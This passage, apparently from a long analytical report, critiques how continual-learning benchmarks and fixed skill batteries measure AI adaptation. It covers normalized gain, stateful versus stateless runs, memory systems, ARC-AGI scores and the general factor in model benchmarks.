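Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. In the stateful run, it keeps its experience throughout the sequence. In the stateless run, the testers reset it before every problem. Gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score, and normalized gain divides this by the room the system had to improve:

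normalized gain = (stateful average − stateless average) / (maximum − stateless average)

Suppose a system averages 0.4 without its history and 0.6 with it, and the maximum is 1. Its normalized gain is 0.2/0.6, or one third. A stronger system that scores 0.8 in both runs has a gain of zero.

Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code averaged 0.551 on the database task with its history and 0.205 without it. Its normalized gain is 0.346/0.795, or 43.6%. Most of the learning visible in this task came from avoiding scores of zero, which systems without a history often received because they failed to answer correctly within the budget.

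Small score differences have a large effect on normalized gain when the baseline is near the maximum. A system that rises from 0.9 to 0.95 has a normalized gain of one half, although a difference of 0.05 could easily be noise. Papers also subtract different baselines. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) compares every learning method with one shared stateless score for each model and task, while Asawa and colleagues give each system its own baseline, so the two sets of gains aren't strictly comparable.

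### Plain history against dedicated memory

Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the highest normalized gain, 25.4%, using plain in-context learning, with only its full history in the input. The researchers compared this with several systems for managing memory. A notepad lets the model keep its own notes, Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex summarise a conversation when it gets long.

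| Model | Full history | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory, but the safer conclusion is that none of these memory systems reliably improved on keeping the full history. ACE did perform worse, costing more than three times as much as GPT-5.4's full history and gaining less than half as much. But Mem0 tied with full history on gain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The margins of error are also wide, at 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

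Even those margins are probably too narrow, because they treat the result without history as exact. The researchers ran most systems five times with their history but only once without it. In poker, GPT-5.4 without memory won between 64.5 and 141.9 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) on the same 120 hands, depending on which memory system it was paired with. Different instructions may explain some of that spread, but luck probably contributed.

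Stored experience can also hurt performance. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds when the testers reset it before each hand, but only 115 when it could keep its notes. Asawa and colleagues also describe systems that drew wrong conclusions early and kept them despite feedback, and systems that relied on outdated information after the database migration. Their table of database results combines questions from before and after the migration, so it doesn't show how much the outdated information lowered scores.

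The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page listed only the paper's 12 systems on 25 November 2026. It had no results for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or anything newer, and the organisers were still working on human baselines. Its figures differed slightly from the paper's. Sonnet 4.6 with full history tied with Claude Code at 24.1%. Mem0 scored 22.4% and GPT-5.4 with full history scored 18.9%, which further weakens the case for plain history.

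Other evidence is similarly mixed. *SCLATE* (2026), which also tested agents over many sessions, found that every memory set-up beat having no memory. But adding a separate memory system to the one already in the harness lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. The research group Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. People can need dozens of games to master it, so 30 may be too few for mastery but should be enough for some progress. Epoch AI stopped publishing its learning results as charts in September, so it is unclear whether newer models do better.

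### Stability and plasticity

A system can achieve a high gain by remembering old lessons or by learning new ones quickly. Researchers call the first ability stability and the second plasticity. The two often conflict, because a system that easily changes what it has learned may also discard good lessons.

Asawa and colleagues split normalized gain between the two by position. Each sequence consists of stretches with different conditions, such as the database before and after the migration. The first problem in a stretch counts toward stability, because the system has only its older experience to go on. The rest count toward plasticity. For each group of problems, the contribution is

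share of all problems × (stateful average − stateless average in the group) / (maximum − stateless average over all problems)

and the two contributions add up to the normalized gain.

Suppose a sequence has four stretches of five problems, and a system scores 0.4 on every problem without its history. With its history, it scores 0.3 on the first problem of each stretch and 0.7 on the others. Stability is 0.2 × (−0.1)/0.6, or −3.3%, and plasticity is 0.8 × 0.3/0.6, or 40%. The total is 36.7%, even though the system's history lowers its score every time conditions change.

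Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability in the study. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost none, so their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. However, stability is measured on very few problems. The database task has two stretches, so two of its 40 questions count toward stability, and one of those is the first question, when the system has no experience. Across the six domains, the first problems of stretches make up about 12% of the weight. Low stability is therefore partly a result of how the sequences are built.

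A failure's position in the sequence also doesn't always show its cause. In the disease task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients in dataset 15. It decided that 28 of them came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate, although it had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies. The researchers classify this as a plasticity failure, which fits the formula because dataset 15 is the third in its stretch, but the agent's mistake was failing to use old knowledge.

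In their example of a stability failure, an agent reacted to its latest score and ignored the longer history. It decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 230 a year with no growth. When that proved too low, it forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

### Passing levels without a reset run

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one task, an engineering team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes missing from that version, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts fixes to the old design, checks the design's security, and finally writes a notice for customers. Later levels reuse the list from level 1 and the tests from level 2.

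The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The model weights stayed frozen, but each harness could keep memories and skills throughout the 120 tasks. In one trial, the agent had a single submission per level. In the other, an agent whose submission failed was told the general kind of mistake and could revise once. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of the 600 levels without feedback and 47.7% with it. With feedback, it completed all five levels in 28 tasks (23.3%).

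These results don't separate learning from prior skill. A strong agent that remembered nothing might pass many of the levels, and the study has no run that resets the agent's memory, which the paper acknowledges would be needed to measure how much retained knowledge contributes. The median gain of 5.3 points from feedback doesn't isolate learning either, because the second trial also gives the agent another try. Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate at level 1 rose from 65% to 74%. At least one of two independent attempts, each with a 65% chance of success, would succeed 88% of the time, so the extra try could explain the whole increase.

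The drop at later levels is also hard to interpret. With feedback, the median system passed level 1 in 62.5% of tasks but reached and passed level 5 in only 8.3%. A failure at any level ends the task, and the grading gets stricter. A submission must satisfy every requirement, and the average number of requirements rises from 18.7 at level 1 to 36.8 at level 5. If an agent stayed equally good at the work and met each requirement independently 98% of the time, its pass rate would still fall from 68% at a typical level 1 to 48% at a typical level 5.

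The median pass rate was 55% at level 2 for tasks where an agent had passed level 1, and 80% at level 5 for tasks where it had passed level 4. The agents could be learning, or the rate could be higher because the tasks that reach level 5 are the ones that suit the agent best. Testers could separate these explanations by starting some agents at a later level with the necessary files already prepared, which the exam allows. If agents that worked through levels 1 to 3 do better at level 4 than fresh agents with the same files, experience probably made the difference.

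### The same tasks with and without a past

Two other tests do include a reset comparison. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The agents received feedback after every task and could write reusable instructions, called skills, for later ones. For comparison, the researchers also did independent runs, in which they erased both the history and the skills before each task.

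Letting agents keep material from earlier tasks, including the skills they had written, raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison separates learning from prior skill, since the model and tasks are the same in both conditions, but it doesn't show that the written skills caused the improvement. In a smaller comparison, agents that started afresh averaged 0.469, agents with skills averaged 0.582, and agents that kept their history and feedback but couldn't write skills averaged 0.585. History and feedback apparently accounted for nearly all the improvement, much as full history did in Continual Learning Bench.

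Guan and colleagues built their sequences from existing benchmarks, an approach Asawa argues can't work. They used a language model to find tasks with related skills and put them in order, and they found gains. Some of these may come from learning how answers are graded. On healthcare questions that require an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.321 to 0.857. A jump that large seems more likely to come from learning the expected form of an answer than from learning medicine. Learning the form is still adaptation, but shallow, and a tester could check for it by explaining the answer format in the independent runs too.

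*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, by Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), gives agents machine-learning problems such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits some data. It has nine families of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each. Five agents worked through every family twice, once keeping their files and conversation between problems and once starting afresh on each one.

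The study measures how early an agent finds good solutions as well as how good its final one is. An agent's search score is its best result so far, averaged over the time limit. An agent that reaches 80 points after five minutes and never improves gets a search score of 67. One that reaches 80 after 15 minutes gets 40, although both finish with 80 points.

| Agent | Gain in search score | Gain in first solution | Gain in final solution |
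|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made all five agents faster on average, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. After a quarter of the time, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. Kimi K3 reached its first working solution about nine minutes sooner with experience. When the researchers counted only improvements after the first solution, experience didn't help any of the agents, so they had learned to get started faster but not to search better.

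The three smaller gains in search score are uncertain. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the whole comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects, but it is larger than the average gain for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4 and nearly as large as the one for Opus 5.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a stateful run can preserve conversation, tools and stored memories together, so a gain doesn't identify which of them helped. In what may be the most useful part of their study, Qin and colleagues tested memory by giving fresh agents summary cards from related problems, cards from unrelated problems, or no cards. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four agents whose results they report. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4,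 however, relevant and irrelevant cards raised the final score by similar amounts. Some of the benefit of memory may therefore come from sensible research advice on any subject.

### How these tests can mislead

A score can rise without any learning if the later tasks are easier. In that case, the score in the stateless run rises too. If a system improves from 0.5 to 0.8 with its history and from 0.4 to 0.7 without it, the gain from history stays at 0.1, and the improvement comes from the tasks getting easier. Without a stateless run, a tester can present the tasks in several random orders and check whether the system does better on the same task when it comes later. Asawa and colleagues do some of this by shuffling problems within each stretch.

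An agent can also improve with experience by remembering answers instead of learning methods. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents attempted the same 97 tasks several times. Before they had stored anything, they did about as well as an agent without a memory. After a failure, they stored the correct rule and used it when the same task came back. The results show that the memory works, but not that the agent can apply the rule elsewhere. Remembered answers produce a sudden jump in performance when a task repeats and little or no gain on altered versions. Qin and colleagues change the target in every problem so that an agent can't resubmit its old solution.

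Continual Learning Bench has a mild form of this problem in its radio monitoring task. The scorer compares every report with the same list of 13 channels, so the correct answer never changes during the 90 scans. A system has to assemble the list from partial evidence, which is a real achievement, but after that it only has to repeat the list. This task also shows some of the clearest gains.

If a sequence of tasks is too short, the system never has to forget anything, because the complete history still fits in the model's input. This gives plain in-context learning an advantage, since a system that selects memories can only lose information. The result might reverse over thousands of tasks. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) addresses this by following agents through a longer series of questions about one database and measuring their performance late in the run, instead of averaging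 over a short run.

Longer runs can also reveal harm that short ones miss. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed its stored memories. The memories helped at first, but after enough rounds the agent did worse than with no memory. In *SCLATE*, the agent Hermes had a small built-in memory that rejected new facts once it was full, so it never stored most of what it was told.

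None of the four tests has reported results for systems that learn by changing their weights. Continual Learning Bench would accept them, but its researchers have tested only systems that store experience as text or files. The stateless scores come from the same frozen model at the start and end of the sequence, and a frozen model can't suffer the catastrophic forgetting that the older measures were designed to detect. If a model did update its weights, a tester would also have to check skills outside the sequence, since learning one company's database might make it worse at French. Asawa expects weight updates to matter most in the long run, but the present results can't support or refute that.

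### The tests against the four requirements

The table applies the checklist derived from Wang's definition.

| Requirement | Continual Learning Bench | Continual Learning Exam | ContinualSkillBench | Continual AutoResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared tasks | Mostly, at launch | Partly | Weakly | Partly |
| Limited data, time and memory | Actions | Submissions | Hardly | Time |
| Improvement through own experience | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
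| Learning lasts and false beliefs change | Partly | Not measured separately | Partly | Partly |

Continual Learning Bench does best on novelty because its designers invented most of the hidden structure. That advantage will fade now that the tasks are public. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) reports that its developers chose their set of memory systems while experimenting on the benchmark, then froze the set before the final evaluation. This is reasonable research practice, but such a system's score partly reflects its developers' experience of the tasks. ContinualSkillBench is weakest on novelty because its tasks come from published benchmarks that models may have trained on. Qin and colleagues disguise the names of public datasets, though an agent might still recognise the data.

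None of the tests limits memory tightly. Continual AutoResearch comes closest to meeting Wang's condition on time, since its clock runs while the agent thinks, but each problem still starts only after the previous one has finished.

Three of the tests show experience from one problem improving work on another, which is more encouraging evidence of lasting learning than anything from a single ARC puzzle. The tests provide weaker evidence of whether a system can revise false beliefs. Conditions change in all six domains of Continual Learning Bench, but the clearest cases in which old knowledge becomes wrong are the database migration and the changes of poker opponent. In radio monitoring, more channels become active, while the ones a system has already found remain correct. Continual AutoResearch includes one equation that breaks a symmetry found in the earlier ones. This checks whether an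 agent tests an old lesson before applying it.

Poker also comes closest to testing retention, because two opponents return after an absence. The first opponent comes back at hand 51, and a player that remembers it should exploit its habits immediately instead of taking another 20 hands to learn them. At the end of the other sequences, testers could add a similar check by giving a copy of the agent some of the earliest problems again, with the details changed so that it can't reuse its old answers.

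## Comparing adaptation tests with fixed batteries of skills

The main alternative to testing adaptation is to list the abilities of an educated person, then test which of them a system has and at what level. Psychologists call such a set of tests a battery. A battery mostly measures skill, so a high score is only indirect evidence of intelligence on Wang's definition. But batteries test a far wider range of abilities than a set of puzzles or games does.

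### Ten abilities and one total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its level in each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of human test results by finding which scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

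| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues use a fixed list of abilities but not a fixed set of questions. They describe tasks and let graders use the best tests available at the time, with rephrased questions to catch models that trained on the originals. This protects the battery from leaks better than a published question set would, though two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

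Long-term memory storage is the part of the battery closest to a test of lasting learning. A grader might ask for an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or for a balance sheet in a format the user explained that week. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current systems, yet they give it only a tenth of the total weight. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall but gained no points in storage.

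Another of the battery's 100 points depends on adaptation in almost exactly Wang's sense. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 got no credit for this test either. Four more points are for induction, or finding the rule behind some examples. About 15 of the 100 points depend on learning something new. GPT-5 earned 2 of those 15 (13%) and 55 of the other 85 (65%).

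The zero for card sorting may be partly due to how the grader presented the cards. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5, three psychological tests along with a record of their earlier moves. The best models matched or beat people on all three tests with text, and did worse with images. Weaker models given pictures of the cards made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to a rule that had already failed.

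Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but they add up the scores for ten abilities, so strong scores can offset a weak one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores before taking a root, would give GPT-5 zero because its score for memory storage is zero. If storage carried half the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 32% and GPT-4 15%. The researchers accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system with 90 points and no storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores with the total.

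Both models are now old, and a grader testing a newer agent would first have to decide what counts as storage. Several agents in the continual-learning tests carried knowledge from task to task in files or a long history. Hendrycks and colleagues call relying on very long inputs a "contortion" that hides the missing ability. Such an agent would deserve at least some of the points under the rule that a memory belongs to the system if the system's own experience filled it.

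### Profiles instead of totals

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten abilities, but it proposes reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms in each one instead of a total score. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, doing the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. Reporting each ability separately keeps severe weaknesses visible. A system at the 99th percentile in nine abilities and the 10th in learning would average about 90, a high score that would hide its weakness in learning.

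Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate abilities. A system that can't take in a correction fails at learning, while one that takes it in and later loses it fails at memory. They also list forgetting as a useful ability, because a system needs to remove outdated or wrong information. This ability is close to Wang's requirement that a system revise false beliefs, and it has no equivalent in Hendrycks's battery.

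By design, the framework covers only what a system achieves, not how. This is harmless for most abilities. Keeping the tasks private, as Burnell and colleagues want, helps, but a learning test also needs a score from before the learning period.

The framework is still a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and in March 2026 DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists learning as one of the five abilities for which good evaluations are scarcest.

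The idea that a battery can test learning predates both proposals. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, argued that a battery tests the ability to learn and adapt, not just stored ability, when neither the agent nor its creators know the tasks in advance. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how much weight they give to learning. A tester could turn a battery into an adaptation test by hiding the tasks, measuring improvement and giving learning most of the points.

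### Should success count for more?

Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin make the case for skill in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, their reply to Wang's 2019 paper. They agree that coping with insufficient knowledge and resources is a key sign of intelligence, but think Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system.

Crosby and Shevlin's "Resilient Expert" knows so much, and has so many backup methods, that it hardly ever faces a shortage. Their example is a bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a running record of its own speed and direction. If one method fails, another usually works. A "Fragile Genius" copes badly with shortage but does something extraordinary, like a composer who writes great symphonies but can't reliably find food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin consider most people Fragile Geniuses, since few of us could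 feed or shelter ourselves without the culture and technology around us.

Wang's own distinctions answer the first case. His condition covers a system's overall situation, so an animal that navigates easily can still meet it by facing shortages elsewhere. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply and imagine an expert with plentiful knowledge in every domain. Wang would presumably call that expert highly skilled and keep "intelligence" for the process that produced the skill. Much of the bee's ability came from evolution, which he doesn't count as adaptation by the individual bee, whereas a surgeon's skill came from decades of personal experience.

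The surgeon is still hard to test, because a tester would see a high, flat score and no learning. Giving the surgeon an unfamiliar task solves this. A language model with frozen weights and no record of past sessions is similar if we count training as part of its life, because it did most of its learning before the test.

The composer is a weaker counterexample. Writing a new symphony means solving problems nobody has solved before, so the composer may adapt very well within music and badly outside it. That would make the composer's intelligence narrow, which Wang's definition allows. Crosby and Shevlin ask only that task success play a somewhat larger role, and a tester can do this by reporting the level of skill alongside the rate of improvement.

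The practical argument for measuring skill is stronger. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, however the system learned to make it. A regulator needs to know whether a model can help someone build a pathogen, even if the model only memorised the method. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves separate such dangerous capabilities from AGI, because these capabilities may arrive before or after it.

But the argument favours a test of the particular job, not a general battery. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues insist that anyone who deploys a system must test it on the actual work.

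Adaptation matters in practice when the job changes. Suppose payroll assistant A gets 95% of cases right and assistant B gets 85%. In July the tax rules change and both fall to 60%. B is back at 85% after a month, while A stays at 60%. Over the year, B averages 83% and A 77.5%, although A would have scored higher in any comparison in January. The developer might restore A's accuracy with an update, and it wouldn't matter to the customer whether the developer or the assistant had done the adapting. An update is less likely to help with a company's internal practices, which the developer never sees.

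### Do the two kinds of test rank systems differently?

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 resemble a fixed battery in that they give the solver a set of independent questions in a familiar format, though they don't cover a broad range of skills. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the player has to collect the evidence needed to solve the task.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
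| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves nearly four fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores less than 6% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Grok 4.7 scores lower than DeepSeek on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 4.2 points higher on the games. That lead is small, equivalent to perfect scores on little more than two of the 55 games. Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5 tie on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but they are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

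The harness could account for much of this difference, but ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for each score. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in the standard harness, while Sonnet 5.5's result came after ARC Prize introduced its adapter. GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two harnesses differed by 80 points at low reasoning effort, so a 70-point gap between two models need not reflect a difference in their ability to learn. We also can't tell from DeepSeek's 5.8% whether the model failed to work out the games or lost track of what it had worked out.

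The order is more stable across the whole list than these examples suggest. Nineteen entries have scores on both the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation falls to about 0.70 without the six entries that score above 96% on the games and also rank near the top on the puzzles. Puzzle scores therefore predict fairly well which models will do better on the games, but they badly understate how far apart the models are.

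Evidence from outside the ARC series is thinner. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, had a 0.87 correlation with ARC-AGI-2 scores when models saw the patterns as images. The same Raven's scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on general benchmarks. These results suggest that abstract visual reasoning may be a separate ability, but the 0.87 correlation is based on six models, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.99.

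### One factor behind most scores

If models that do well on one test do well on nearly all of them, a tester might not need a separate measure of adaptation. Psychologists noticed this pattern in people in 1904 and named the common element *g*, for general intelligence. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, that sum typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

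In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single general factor explained 90% of the variance in language models' scores on five benchmarks. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which inflates this figure, and removing the trend over time reduced it to 77%. Krakauer also cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of tests.

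| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (77% without the time trend) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | – | Drawn from a set of 39 | About half |

The methods differ, but the share is smaller where there are more tests, as one would expect if the small sets contain several versions of the same test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that including both old and new models in a sample raises such correlations.

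*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models that found three factors rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for evaluating AI, attributes the disagreement between studies mainly to changing populations of models and overly narrow sets of benchmarks.

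Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after the first reasoning models in September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common, and usually much more by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

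Krakauer also removes the general factor from the scores and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, which he interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. But much of the negative correlation follows from the subtraction itself. Once we subtract a model's general level from its five scores, the remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a high one forces others down. Five such remainders have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. The exceptions are more informative: competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with coding.

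### What a general factor would mean for adaptation

A general factor summarises the tests used to derive it. Most of these benchmarks give fixed questions to a model that starts afresh each time, so the factor may largely describe skill. Ilić and Gignac concluded, according to Krakauer, that their factor reflects achievement more than intelligence. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge.

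*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, analyzed human groups together with AI models. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both. The analysis separated four abilities, and the two ARC puzzle sets helped define one, which the researchers called fluid intelligence. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs agreed on the four abilities only after they added assumptions, for example that experts do at least as well as generalists on everything.

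Even a very high correlation wouldn't make skill and adaptation the same quantity. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Skill and adaptation can likewise rise together because AI companies improve many things in each release. Experiments that change one quantity and hold the other fixed are better evidence than correlations. The continual-learning tests do this by comparing an agent that keeps its history with the same agent reset before each task. The gain from keeping history doesn't simply increase with the strength of the model. In Continual Learning Bench, Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the margins of error were wide.

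Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor, the tendency of scores on different tasks to rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each one. A skill battery would be a good substitute for an adaptation test in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would mostly measure what developers had prepared for.

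Epoch AI cites a smaller second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. This component distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at working as agents and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test at its launch in March 2026, when leading models with high scores on other benchmarks got less than 1%. The steep rise in scores since then is consistent with either world, because developers may have trained their models on similar games.

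### Should people be the measure of "general"?

Both batteries treat people as the standard of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, who want speed of adaptation to replace AGI as the goal, object that human intelligence isn't general. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people judge other abilities by human standards. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant because other people are so bad at chess, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues needlessly narrow, and also inconsistent because it labels a human range of abilities "general".

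Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. Wang's definition gives Goldfeder and colleagues some support, because he considers limited resources essential, and a system that needs unlimited resources to be general isn't general under that condition. But his idea of generality doesn't require success on every problem. A person who tries an unfamiliar task and improves at it meets his standard, even if they end up as far below the machine as Carlsen is.

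The objection is a bigger problem for fixed batteries than for adaptation tests. A system that can't hear loses 10 of the 100 points in Hendrycks's battery however well it learns, and a system that senses its surroundings with lasers gains no points for that ability. Burnell and colleagues accept that future versions of their list will have to include abilities that people lack.

People have a more modest role in ARC-AGI-3. Their move counts show that a game can be learned and roughly how much exploration it takes, but the scoring does not require a machine to learn as people do. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance can be a useful reference early in development. Without it, testers could compare systems only with one another, as Wang's ranking does.
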